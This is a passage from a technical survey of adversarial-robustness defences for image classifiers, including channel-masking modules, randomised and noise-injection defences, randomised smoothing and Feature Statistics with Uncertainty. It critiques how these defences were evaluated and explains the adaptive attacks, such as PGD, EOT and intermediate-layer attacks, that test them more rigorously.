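CIFS, which Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, proposed as a successor, scores channels by their influence on a prediction. A small "probe" network A takes the features z and makes a provisional prediction. The module finds the k classes with the highest provisional logits, normally k = 2, and computes how much their sum would change if every value in a channel rose by the same small amount:

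g_c = ∂/∂δ_c Σ_{i in top k} A(z + δ)_i, at δ = 0

A softmax over the g_c then gives a mask with one positive number per channel, and z is multiplied by this mask. Yan and colleagues use a probe because computing the same gradient through the network's own later layers would require higher-order derivatives in training. They put one module after each of the last two residual blocks and train everything on a weighted average of the final and provisional losses. As in CAS, the true label replaces the top prediction during training, and the mask is deterministic.

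Setting k = 2 is meant to protect the mask when the probe is wrong. Under PGD, the base model ranked the true class first for 46.62% of images but in the top two for 71.71%. A mask built from two classes can therefore still favour the right channels after an attacker has fooled the probe. In Yan and colleagues' tests with k = 1, any image that fooled the probe also fooled the network. When they attacked only the probe with k = 2, the network's final accuracy was about six points higher than the probe's.

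Even with the new formula, the gradient of the final output still gives little information about how to change the mask. The last module's probe is linear, so the derivative of each logit is a row of fixed weights, and g is the sum of two such rows. The mask therefore depends on the image only through which two classes rank highest, and it changes in jumps, as in CAS.

### How the joint loss is weighted

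Bai and colleagues attacked with the same β that they used in training, but an attacker is free to choose another. Yan and colleagues tried seven values between zero, which ignores the auxiliary classifiers, and infinity, which ignores the final output. They also attacked each auxiliary classifier separately. The results below are for a ResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD, where the base model had 46.62% accuracy:

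| Loss that the attack maximises | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.45% | 52.64% |
| Joint loss, β = 2 | 49.76% | 51.23% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers, no final output | 47.06% | 51.45% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 45.29% | 54.96% |

With β = 2, CAS appears to improve on the base model by three points. When the attack targets only the first auxiliary classifier, CAS is more than a point worse than the base model, so an evaluation using only β = 2 would have got the sign of the effect wrong.

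The 88.45% is higher than the network's 86.73% accuracy on clean images, so this attack helped the classifier. Negative channel weights may explain this. Suppose a channel has weight −2 for the true class in the auxiliary classifier and −1 in the final layer. Their product is +2, so an attack on the final output lowers the activation to reduce the true class's score. But lowering the activation raises the auxiliary classifier's score for the true class, which makes the module more likely to choose the right weights. CIFS masks are never negative, and attacking only the final output worked almost as well on CIFS as the best joint loss did.

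The search does not rule out stronger attacks. Yan and colleagues report the lowest accuracy for any one weighting, but a real attacker can choose the best weighting for each image. Counting an image as broken if any weighting breaks it could only lower the reported accuracy. Their search also varies the weights of the loss terms but not the terms themselves. Maximising cross-entropy on the probe favours pushing the true class out of first place, but a mask with k = 2 loses the true class only when it falls to third or lower. A loss designed for CIFS would push the true class below second place.

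Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate such design work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that automates part of this work by searching over combinations of reusable attack components. It outperformed AutoAttack in tests on 24 defences. The search can only combine the components it is given, so a person still has to devise a loss like the one above.

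### Gains that depend on the training epoch

Adversarially trained networks often lose robustness late in training as they overfit to the attacked training images. The CIFS results above come from the last epoch, by which time the base model's accuracy under 20-step PGD had fallen from 50.64% to 46.62%, while CIFS had lost much less. When Yan and colleagues compared each network at its best epoch under 100-step PGD, CIFS had 49.76% accuracy and the base ResNet-18 had 49.47%. On the larger WideResNet-28-10, the base model did better, with 54.17% compared with 52.03% for CIFS.

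So CIFS mainly prevents a decline that keeping an earlier copy of the network would also avoid. The same is largely true of CAS. In Bai and colleagues' own AutoAttack results, its advantage was 2.84 points at the last epoch but only 0.82 at the best one.

### Separating and recalibrating features

Kim and colleagues objected to suppression because the suppressed features may still contain useful information. Their module, Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), is meant to repair those features. It scores each activation, whereas CAS and CIFS score whole channels.

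A "separation net" of three convolutional blocks takes the feature map f and returns a score r for each activation, higher if the activation seems more robust. A hard yes-or-no mask would have no useful gradient, so FSR uses the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, a common way to imitate random binary choices with a smooth function. For two options, Kim and colleagues' formula simplifies to

m = sigmoid( (r + g₁ − g₂) / τ )

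where g₁ and g₂ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature, set to 0.1. At test time they replace both draws with the same constant, so the noise cancels and the mask is simply sigmoid(10r). It is deterministic, and an attacker has no randomness to average over.

The mask splits the features into a robust part, f⁺ = m·f, and a non-robust part, f⁻ = (1 − m)·f. A "recalibration net" R, also made of three convolutional blocks, computes a correction for the non-robust part. The module adds everything back together:

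output = f⁺ + f⁻ + (1 − m)·R(f⁻) = f + (1 − m)·R(f⁻)

FSR therefore returns its input plus a correction, which acts mainly where the scores are low.

Two extra losses, computed with a small auxiliary classifier used only in training, determine what each part represents. The separation loss trains this classifier to predict the true class from f⁺ and the most likely wrong class from f⁻. The recalibration loss trains it to predict the true class from the corrected f⁻. Kim and colleagues add both losses to the usual adversarial training loss, each with weight one.

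On a ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.22% to 52.47%, and under AutoAttack from 44.11% to 46.41%. Clean accuracy fell from 85.02% to 81.46%. A version that recalibrated all the features without separating them reached 45.47% under AutoAttack, so the mask itself accounts for less than half of the AutoAttack gain. Some of the benefit may come from the extra layers, which add about 11% to the network's parameters.

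Kim and colleagues take the AutoAttack gain as evidence against gradient masking. It is some evidence, but a smooth mask can still have a poor gradient. The slope of sigmoid(10r) is 2.5 at r = 0 and about 0.0005 at r = 1. If most scores lie beyond ±1, the mask is close to the hard mask that the relaxation was meant to avoid, and almost no gradient flows back through the separation net. An attacker could keep τ = 0.1 in the forward pass and use a larger τ in the backward pass, which is a form of BPDA. The attacker could also add a loss on the auxiliary classifier to make the separation net mislabel features. The attacks in the main FSR paper all target the final output.

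### Attacks on intermediate features

An attacker doesn't need the defender to provide an auxiliary classifier. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) had already reported that the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable to small changes, and introduced an attack through those layers that performed about as well as PGD. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, took this further. In its simplest form, their method works like this:

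1. Choose an intermediate layer of the defended network and leave all the network's weights unchanged.
2. Train a new classifier to predict the label from that layer's features.
3. Run PGD on the image to maximise the new classifier's loss.
4. Give the resulting image to the full network and check its final label.

In tests on seven defended networks with high reported robustness under PGD, images made by attacking an early layer often fooled the final output too. Errors in one layer's features grow in later layers. The full attack, LAFEAT, combines the intermediate losses with momentum, a better step-size schedule and other known improvements.

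None of the seven networks had a learned mask, so there are no results for CAS, CIFS or FSR. But the method suits such modules well. If the attacker chooses a layer before the mask, the gradient doesn't pass through the mask, so the mask's jumps or flat regions cannot interfere with it.

### Activation amplification and attenuation

The most recent module in this line is A3, from Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. It has far fewer parameters than FSR and rescales channels instead of rebuilding them. A single linear layer and a Gumbel-softmax produce a mask m with one value per channel. Let s₁ be the total size of all activations and s₂ the total within the mask. The module computes

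q = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

and multiplies channels inside the mask by 1 − q and those outside it by q. With s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, for example, q is about 0.67, so the masked channels shrink to a third of their size and the others to two thirds.

A3 adds an amplified mode, in which flipping a sign makes the module multiply the channels by 1 + q and 2 − q instead of attenuating them. During training, the network also classifies images in this mode, and the results serve as bad examples. One loss penalises the network whenever the attenuated version of an attacked image has a higher classification loss than the amplified version. Another pulls the attenuated logits of clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from the amplified ones. At test time the module only attenuates. Gonçalves and colleagues do not state whether they also fix the Gumbel noise at test time, as FSR does.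 If they leave it random, an attacker should average gradients over several draws.

They tested A3 with PGD, the CW attack and AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, A3 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by 9.5 points, from 49.12% to 58.66%. Under AutoAttack, the strongest attack they used, the gain was 3.0 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%. Across two network sizes and three training methods on CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.4 points.

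Switching the module off in the trained network reduced accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.28% to 46.72%, so 2.4 points of the 3.0-point gain come from how A3 changes training and about half a point from the module's effect at test time. Under 20-step PGD, switching it off reduced accuracy by 7.1 points. The module's rescaling therefore hinders PGD with cross-entropy substantially but adds very little protection against a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

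Gonçalves and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Accuracy fell with more PGD steps and with larger bounds, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. These checks make severe masking unlikely, but they did not reveal the eleven-point gap between PGD and AutoAttack on the same network. No attack in the paper targets the mask or the scaling factor.

Several of these papers also re-tested earlier modules. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

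| Tested by | Base model | CAS | CIFS | FSR | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, last epoch | 41.90% | 44.74% | – | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues, best epoch | 46.58% | 47.40% | – | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues, last epoch | 44.00% | 42.70% | 46.20% | – | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 44.11% | 44.23% | 43.94% | 46.41% | – |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% | 45.92% | 47.28% |

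Yan and colleagues used only two of AutoAttack's attacks, on 2,000 images, so their row is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, CAS and CIFS show a clear gain only in their designers' own tests. In other researchers' tests, they were about as robust as the base model or slightly less so. FSR did better, gaining 1.6 points in the only independent test of it in these papers. None of the papers independently re-tests A3.

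Bai and colleagues' best-epoch network, with no module, scored 46.58%, slightly more than FSR in either test and 0.7 points less than A3. The comparison is rough because training settings differ between the papers, but it suggests that choosing the right epoch may help nearly as much as any of these masks.

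## Random noise in hidden layers and the attacks that average over it

Nearly all the modules discussed so far return the same output every time they receive the same image. If a module draws random numbers at prediction time, an attack on it may fail only because the gradient was noisy. Chance also affects the score, because the network may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

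### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning in 2018. The method randomly sets some activations to zero at each layer, with probabilities that depend on their absolute size, and scales up the rest. This slightly lowers clean accuracy.

The designers tested the defence only with attacks that take a single step along the gradient. Athalye and colleagues object that a gradient from one draw of the noise is a poor guide to how the network behaves on other draws. Their attack took many steps and, at each one, summed the gradients from ten independent draws. The backward pass also divided by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Averaging alone would not have fixed this, so they repaired it separately. With both changes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031, which is about 8/255.

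### Noise with a learned scale

Later designs train the noise together with the network. Parametric noise injection (He et al., 2019) adds Gaussian noise to the weights during adversarial training, which also makes the hidden activations random. Each weight w becomes w + a·η, where η is a random draw and the scale a is trainable. Training can shrink a wherever noise raises the loss, so the finished network may be much less random than its design suggests.

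In feature-level stochastic smoothing, which Addepalli, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, the noise goes into the features directly. An encoder turns an image x into two vectors, μ(x) and s(x), and a small classifier M receives

μ(x) + s(x) · η

where η is a vector of standard normal noise and the multiplication is element by element. The whole network stays differentiable, because η enters the calculation as a plain number. Extra training losses keep the features close to a standard normal distribution and push the predictions with noise towards the predictions without it. At test time the defence draws 100 noise vectors, doubles their size, and returns the class with the most votes. Only M has to run 100 times, so the cost rises by about 2%.

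Setting η to zero turns off the noise, which shows how much it contributes. Under the strongest of six attacks on each CIFAR-10 image, at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 50.64% without noise and 51.00% with the vote. The vote lowered clean accuracy from 80.51% to 77.68%. On CIFAR-100 it left robust accuracy unchanged at 25.57% and lowered clean accuracy by more than four points. The best competing method reached 49.80% on CIFAR-10, so most of the 1.2-point improvement over it comes from training.

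Addepalli and colleagues also report that averaging gradients over several noise draws did not make PGD stronger. This is plausible because this network is trained to make consistent predictions with and without noise, so gradients from different draws should point in similar directions.

The noise is more useful for deciding when to give no answer. If the winning class gets too few votes, the defence can reject the image. With a threshold that rejects at most 10% of the clean images that the network would have classified correctly, accuracy on accepted images under attack was 56.16%. The best competing method, which rejects images when its confidence is low, reached 53.01%.

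### How the error falls with the number of draws

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker steps along the average gradient from K independent draws of the noise. This average is an unbiased estimate of the expected gradient for any K. If the gradient for one pixel has standard deviation s across draws, the estimate's error has standard deviation s/√K, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

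PGD under the ℓ∞ bound uses only the sign of each component. Suppose that a pixel's gradient has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, and follows a normal distribution. Then the attack gets the sign right this often:

| Draws per step (K) | Standard deviation of the error | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 74% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 81% |
| 200 | 0.35 | 99.8% |

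If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 5, a single draw would give the right sign 98% of the time. So no value of K is adequate for every defence. The evaluator has to raise K until accuracy stops falling, and report the accuracy at each value.

Taking many steps also averages out noise, provided each step uses a new draw. With K = 1, the pixel in the example moves the right way in about 58 of 100 steps and the wrong way in 42, so it still moves a net 16 steps in the right direction. This assumes a constant average gradient and ignores the bound. If the attacker reuses one draw for the whole attack, every step repeats the same error, and the pixel has a 42% chance of going all the way to the wrong side.

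Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly resizes and pads the input image. They attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. When they used EOT to optimise over the full distribution of patterns, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

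In Feature Statistics with Uncertainty, a 2025 defence, the size of the noise also depends on the other images in the batch, and EOT does not account for them.

### A purification defence under 200 draws

Yoon and colleagues' 2021 defence works on the input image, but its re-test gives unusually clear numbers. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the image and then removes it in ten steps with a trained denoising network. It repeats this ten times, averages the resulting class probabilities and returns the most probable class. Yoon and colleagues reported 69.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with a base classifier that has no robustness.

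Their strongest attack combined PGD and EOT with BPDA, using the identity function as a stand-in for the denoising. Croce and colleagues point out that the stand-in is unnecessary, because the denoising consists of ordinary network evaluations that the attacker can differentiate through. They ran ten steps of APGD with 200 draws at each step, or 2,000 draws per image. Accuracy on 1,000 images was 33.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points across five evaluations of the same attacked images.

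The re-test also replaced the identity function with true gradients, so the larger K does not explain the whole 36-point drop. The 33.7% figure also does not establish how robust the defence is, because ten steps is a short attack and a longer one could lower it further.

Croce and colleagues measured the effect of randomness more directly when they re-tested Mao and colleagues' defence, which also alters the input image. Accuracy was 58.4% with the randomness active and 16 draws per step, and 56.4% with the random seed fixed to make the defence deterministic. Randomness therefore added about two points of accuracy against this attack.

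### Averaging losses, averaging outputs and predicting from one draw

Papers on randomised defences often say that they "average over the noise", which can describe the attacker's objective or the defender's way of predicting. Let p_r be the probability that the network gives the true class under draw r. An attacker can maximise the average loss,

E_r [ −log p_r ]

or the loss of the average output,

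−log E_r [ p_r ]

Suppose two equally likely draws give the correct label probabilities of p = 0.9 and p = 0.1. The average loss is 1.20, and the loss of the average output is 0.69. In a two-class problem, the gradient of the average loss weights each draw's logit margin by 1 − p, which is 0.1 for the first draw and 0.9 for the second, so the attack puts nine times as much weight on the draw that already gives the wrong label. The gradient of the loss of the average output weights each draw by p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both. Averaging the logit margins also gives the draws equal weight, and avoids the tiny gradients that cross-entropy produces when the network is very confident.

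The defender can predict from one draw of the noise, as stochastic activation pruning does, or combine many. Combining draws can make the same network look much more or much less robust. Suppose the network mislabels an attacked image on 10% of draws. A single draw gives the correct label 90% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 draws is almost always correct. If a stronger attack raises the error rate to 60% and the errors all fall in one class, a single draw is correct 40% of the time, but the vote is wrong about 98% of the time.

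Accuracy measured on single draws therefore does not apply to a vote, or vice versa. The evaluator should attack and score the rule the defender intends to use, which for Yoon and colleagues' defence is the average of ten outputs.

### Counting success on fresh noise

An attack with 100 steps usually runs the network at least 100 times, and each run is a chance for the noise alone to produce a wrong label. If the network mislabels an image on 10% of draws, the probability of at least one wrong label in 100 steps is

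1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99997

An evaluation that counts an image as broken after any wrong label will almost certainly count this one as broken, even if the attack has not changed it and the network labels it correctly on 90% of fresh draws.

The same accident can also make a defence look too strong. Many attacks stop and return the current image as soon as the network mislabels it. Here, the network mislabels that image on only 10% of noise draws, so testing it on fresh noise gives 90% accuracy. If the attack had continued, it might have found an image that the network mislabels on 90% of draws.

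To avoid both errors, the evaluator should run the attack to the end and choose the final image by its average loss over many draws. The evaluator should then score that image on new draws, just as researchers test a trained model on data it has not seen.

Athalye and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful only if the network gives a wrong label ten times out of ten. Even by this rule, the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning was below 10% at ε = 0.031, so lucky draws cannot explain its failure. The rule strongly favours the defender, because an attack that makes the network mislabel an image on 90% of draws has only a 35% chance of counting as successful. It is therefore useful for refuting a claim of robustness, but the average over fresh draws gives a better estimate of accuracy.

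In some applications an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong label. With a 10% error rate, seven attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of getting one. A threat model for a randomised defence should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### When noise gives real robustness

Noise can make attacks fail even when it doesn't spoil the gradients. Suppose one change to an image fools the network only under noise draw A, another fools it only under draw B, and the two draws are equally likely. An attacker who knew the draw in advance would always succeed. But the attacker must choose a change before the draw, so the network keeps 50% accuracy. Averaging over draws cannot lower this figure, and EOT with a large K would measure it correctly.

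Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, uses noise to prove robustness. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. Changing the image slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies by a small distance relative to its width. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote shares can change only a little, whatever the network computes. If the top class wins with probability p > ½, no change with an ℓ2 length below

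R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.32.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the procedure estimates it. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the following standard version.

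1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. Give no answer if the bound is ½ or less. Otherwise, certify the radius R that follows from it.

Steps 1 and 2 use separate copies, which is another case of scoring on fresh noise. In Dhar and colleagues' comparison, basic smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified 60.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25, 26.1% at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. At this noise level, 100,000 copies are too few to certify any image at radius 1, because even if they all agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of only 0.95.

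These guarantees hold against any attack, but they apply only to the vote. They are also small compared with the usual ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, which allows a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74 if all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the full amount.

The robustness proof for noise added to the image does not automatically apply to noise in hidden layers. The proof requires the noise distributions around the original and changed inputs to overlap, but the layers before the noise may turn a small change in the image into a large change in the features. If those layers multiply distances by at most Λ, a certified radius of R for the features becomes R/Λ for the image. Ordinary networks have no useful limit on Λ. The formula for R also assumes that the amount of noise does not depend on the input.

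### Three defences from 2025 and 2026

Dhar and colleagues address the problem of Λ directly with HyCAS, a defence that replaces ordinary convolutions with three parallel streams containing random filters and random masks. HyCAS limits the network so that a change to the image can move the average logits by at most twice the ℓ2 length of that change. If Δ is the gap between the top two average logits, no change shorter than Δ/4 can alter the averaged prediction.

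With σ = 0.5, HyCAS has a certified accuracy of 23.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.5 and 12.5% at radius 2. Covering every change within 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74, which lies between these two. At the same noise level, HyCAS had 70.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. More than 46 points of that accuracy are therefore supported only by empirical evidence, which depends on the attack.

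That attack holds the internal noise fixed while it builds each adversarial image. The evaluator then scores the image with one fresh draw. Dhar and colleagues argue that fixed noise keeps the gradients well defined, and they take the results as a sign that gradient masking is not responsible. But a well-defined gradient for one draw can be a poor estimate of the average gradient over draws. With K = 1 and the same draw at every step, more steps cannot average out the error. The experiment mainly measures how well adversarial images transfer from one draw to another.

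The HyCAS evaluation ran APGD with 20 steps and five random restarts. Restarts help against local peaks of the loss, but each run still fits its image to a single random draw. The other attacks were PGD and AutoAttack, so any gradient-free check must have come from AutoAttack. Adding the random masks raised accuracy under PGD from 66.7% to 70.1%, but this protocol cannot show whether the gain reflects robustness or attacks that failed to transfer between draws. On chest X-rays, AutoAttack at 8/255 lowered HyCAS's accuracy from 89.5% to 86.9%, while an ordinary adversarially trained network lost about 15 points. Running the same attacks with new draws at every step, and with K = 1, 20 and 200, would test whether this difference is real.

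Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used far more draws. Their network represents features as oscillators, which are short vectors of fixed length that start at random positions, then rotate and pull on one another for a few steps. They pretrained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trained it as a classifier without adversarial examples. Its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 86.81% on clean images and 76.63% under attack at 8/255.

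The attack was the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which consists of two variants of APGD, with K = 20. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD with K = 5 and five restarts, and accuracy fell from 79.80% after 10 steps to 76.10% after 100. A version of the network without random starting positions, trained with slightly different settings, scored 76.81%. The network's robustness to these attacks is therefore unlikely to come from noise, and raising K to 200 would probably change little.

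But a large K does not help if the gradients are poor for some other reason, and the transfer results suggest that they are. PGD images made on a separate ResNet-50 lowered accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the white-box result. Transferred images were also stronger under the ℓ2 norm, lowering accuracy to 78.52%, compared with 82.11% for direct PGD. A white-box attacker can always run a transfer attack too, so 70.59% is the paper's best upper bound on robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the ℓ∞ discrepancy and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

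They also cite Square Attack, which left accuracy at 81.81%, as evidence that the gradients are informative. This evidence is weak when the network is randomised, because Square Attack compares the output before and after a random change to the image, and the noise can reverse that comparison unless the attack averages over draws of the noise.

The transfer results also cast doubt on the benefit of pretraining. Pretraining raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.7 points, from 64.98% to 76.63%, but accuracy against transferred images rose by only 3.5 points, from 67.05% to 70.59%. Much of the apparent gain under AutoAttack may come from gradients that are harder for the attack to use.

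*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, by Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), presents a contrasting defence that averages many outputs without randomness. It shifts the image by every whole-pixel offset up to d in each direction, which gives (2d + 1)² copies. It then computes the features of each copy, shifts them back into place, and averages them. Because the list of shifts is fixed, a white-box attacker can backpropagate through all the copies and get the exact gradient, with no K to choose and no sampling error.

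Lao and colleagues added this step to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Under 100 steps of PGD, accuracy rose from 46.37% to 55.17% when the attacker did not know about the defence, and to 52.39% when the attacker used the gradients from every copy. The informed attack therefore removed about a third of the gain, leaving six points. It also took eight times as long, which Lao and colleagues count in the defence's favour. Athalye and colleagues reject this kind of argument, because making adversarial examples slower to compute does not make a defence more robust.

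The remaining six points are better evidence than a transfer test would give, but they come from PGD alone. For AutoAttack, the paper reports 49.78% against an attacker who does not know about the defence, compared with 44.11% for the base model. It gives no figure for an informed attacker. If the test used AutoAttack's default output for the base model, about 59% of the images were unchanged clean pictures. Running AutoAttack through all the shifted copies would avoid this problem without requiring EOT.

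## Feature Statistics with Uncertainty: how the module works and what its gradient contains

In Feature Statistics with Uncertainty (FSU), the size of the random noise depends partly on the other images in the batch, whereas in the randomised defences described so far it depends on the image itself, the trained weights or a fixed setting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, measure how much two simple statistics of the hidden features vary across the batch, and add noise in proportion to that variation.

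Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, in which Li and colleagues (2022) tried to help networks handle images unlike those in the training set, such as photographs of real streets after training on video game scenes. Li and colleagues argue that the mean and standard deviation of a feature channel carry the characteristics of the training domain, so they varied both at random to prepare the network for other domains. Wang and colleagues use a similar module against adversarial examples, and keep it on during attacks and predictions as well as in training.

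### The equations

For a batch of B images, let u_b be the features of image b in one channel of the feature map. The module works as follows.

1. For each image, compute the mean μ_b and the standard deviation σ_b of the channel over all its positions.
2. Compute how much these two numbers vary across the batch, where μ̄ and σ̄ are their batch averages:

   S_μ = √( (1/B) · Σ_b (μ_b − μ̄)² )

   S_σ = √( (1/B) · Σ_b (σ_b − σ̄)² )

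3. For each image, draw two independent standard normal numbers, ε_b and η_b, and resample the statistics:

   μ′_b = μ_b + α · ε_b · S_μ

   σ′_b = σ_b + β · η_b · S_σ

4. Rebuild the features with the new statistics, and pass the result v_b to the next layer:

   v_b = σ′_b · (u_b − μ_b)/σ_b + μ′_b

Every channel has its own S_μ and S_σ, and its own random draws. The settings α and β control the strength of the noise.

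Suppose α = 1 and a batch of four images has channel means of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The standard deviation of these means, S_μ, is 1.118, so the third image's new mean comes from a normal distribution centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1.118. A batch with means of 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 has the same average, 2.5, but its S_μ is 0.224, so each image gets a fifth as much noise.

### Why resampling is supposed to help

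Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks shrink the spread of these statistics. In the example, the second batch could be the first one after an attack that moved every mean four fifths of the way towards the average. Resampling widens the spread again, and by their calculation it multiplies the variance of the channel means by 1 + α². They describe this as a calibration that recovers some of the domain characteristics the classifier needs.

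The first version of the paper says that attacks "will shift" the distributions of feature statistics, while the revised abstract says that they "tend to". The weaker wording is more accurate, because the proofs rely on assumptions about convex hulls, an unchanged mean and an attack with many steps. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages. For the means of a single channel, it is the range from the lowest to the highest.

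An attack can keep the channel means inside that range, and their average unchanged, without shrinking their spread. Suppose a channel's mean is low for dogs and high for cats, and a batch contains two dogs at 1 and two cats at 4, so S_μ is 1.5. Moving both dogs to 4 and both cats to 1 may well get all four images misclassified, but it leaves the range, average and spread unchanged. The spread falls to zero halfway through, when all four means pass 2.5, and then widens again, so the final spread depends on where the attack stops.

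Separate evidence suggests that attacks do change the spread. *USAD* (2026) detects adversarial examples using two signals, one of which is the difference in feature spread between adversarial and clean images, and it outperforms earlier detectors against various attacks. But a detector can use this difference whether the spread shrinks or grows, while Wang and colleagues' argument holds only if it shrinks.

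FSU adds noise in proportion to the spread that remains, so if an attack does shrink the spread, the most compressed batches get the least noise. With α = 1, the factor 1 + α² doubles the variance, which raises the attacked batch's spread from 0.224 to about 0.316, compared with 1.118 in the clean batch. Restoring the clean spread would take an α of about 4.9, which would add far too much noise to a clean batch.

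### The average output is the original feature

Substituting step 3 into step 4 gives

v_b = u_b + α · ε_b · S_μ + β · η_b · S_σ · (u_b − μ_b)/σ_b

The first term is the feature that entered the module. The other two have an average of zero, because ε_b and η_b do. So the expected output is u_b, as Wang and colleagues also find in their own calculation of the mean. The variance at each position follows from the same line:

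α² · S_μ² + β² · S_σ² · (u_b − μ_b)²/σ_b²

The variance formula printed in the paper has α and β the other way round, which matters only if the two settings differ.

The term "reconstruction" therefore overstates what FSU does. The closed-loop controller moved each activation towards a surface learned from clean images, but FSU has no such reference. If an attack has moved an image's channel mean from 3 to 2.6, the module draws a new mean centred on 2.6, and the draw is as likely to move the mean further from 3 as back towards it.

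### What reaches the label after average pooling

The effect of this noise on the prediction depends on the layers that follow. Wang and colleagues put the module after the fourth block, in what they call the latent space before the classification layer. In a standard ResNet-18, only average pooling and a linear layer follow that block. The pooling replaces each channel with its mean over all positions, and the linear layer turns those means into logits.

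For this arrangement, one can derive the effect on the logits exactly from the published equations. The quantity (u_b − μ_b)/σ_b averages to zero over the positions of a channel, since subtracting the mean guarantees it. Pooling therefore removes the β term completely, in every draw:

pooled v_b = μ_b + α · ε_b · S_μ

Half of the module does nothing in this position. The setting β has no effect on the prediction, and because the cancellation holds for every u_b, it has no effect on the gradient either.

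The linear layer multiplies the pooled value of each channel c by a weight W_kc and adds the results to get the logit of class k. Writing b for the image and c for the channel, the logit is

logit_k = base logit_k + α · Σ_c W_kc · ε_bc · S_μ,c

On average, then, every logit equals that of the base model. Now take the margin between the true class y and a rival class k. With the module off, call it m. With the module on, the margin is normally distributed around m, with standard deviation

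s = α · √( Σ_c (W_yc − W_kc)² · S_μ,c² )

The true class scores higher than the rival class with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is above one half exactly when the base model ranks the true class higher. With two classes, a majority vote over many draws would therefore return the base model's label.

Take two channels with weight differences of 1 and −1 and spreads of 0.3 and 0.4. With α = 1, s is 0.5. The base model has 0% accuracy on any image with a negative margin, but the defended model does better:

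| Base model's margin m | Chance of the correct label when s = 0.5 | When s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 58% | 84% |
| −0.1 | 42% | 16% |
| −1 | 2% | below 0.1% |

An early-stopping attack produces barely misclassified images, and the noise gives these the correct label nearly half the time. If the attack continues to a margin of −1, almost all of this benefit disappears. The last column shows the same images in a batch with a fifth of the spread, where those just over the boundary benefit much less.

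The derivation doesn't hold for every placement of the module. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Wang and colleagues put the module after the first pooling layer, followed by more layers. Zero-mean noise can then change the mean of later features. For example, if a feature of 0 becomes +1 or −1 with equal probability, a ReLU turns it into 1 or 0, which averages 0.5, while the base model's ReLU returns 0. The β term also matters in this placement, because the later layers receive the whole feature map and not just its mean. The derivation would also fail near the end of a network if there were a ReLU between the module and the pooling, or if the pooling used small windows.

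### Wider spread and information about the class

Resampling can restore the spread of the means without restoring the original differences between images. In the earlier example, the attacked means are 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The fourth image still has a higher mean than the first, and multiplying every distance from 2.5 by five would recover the original 1, 2, 3 and 4 exactly. If FSU instead restores the spread with α = 4.9, it adds independent noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 to each mean. Most of the restored spread is then noise, and the fourth image ranks above the first in only 65% of draws.

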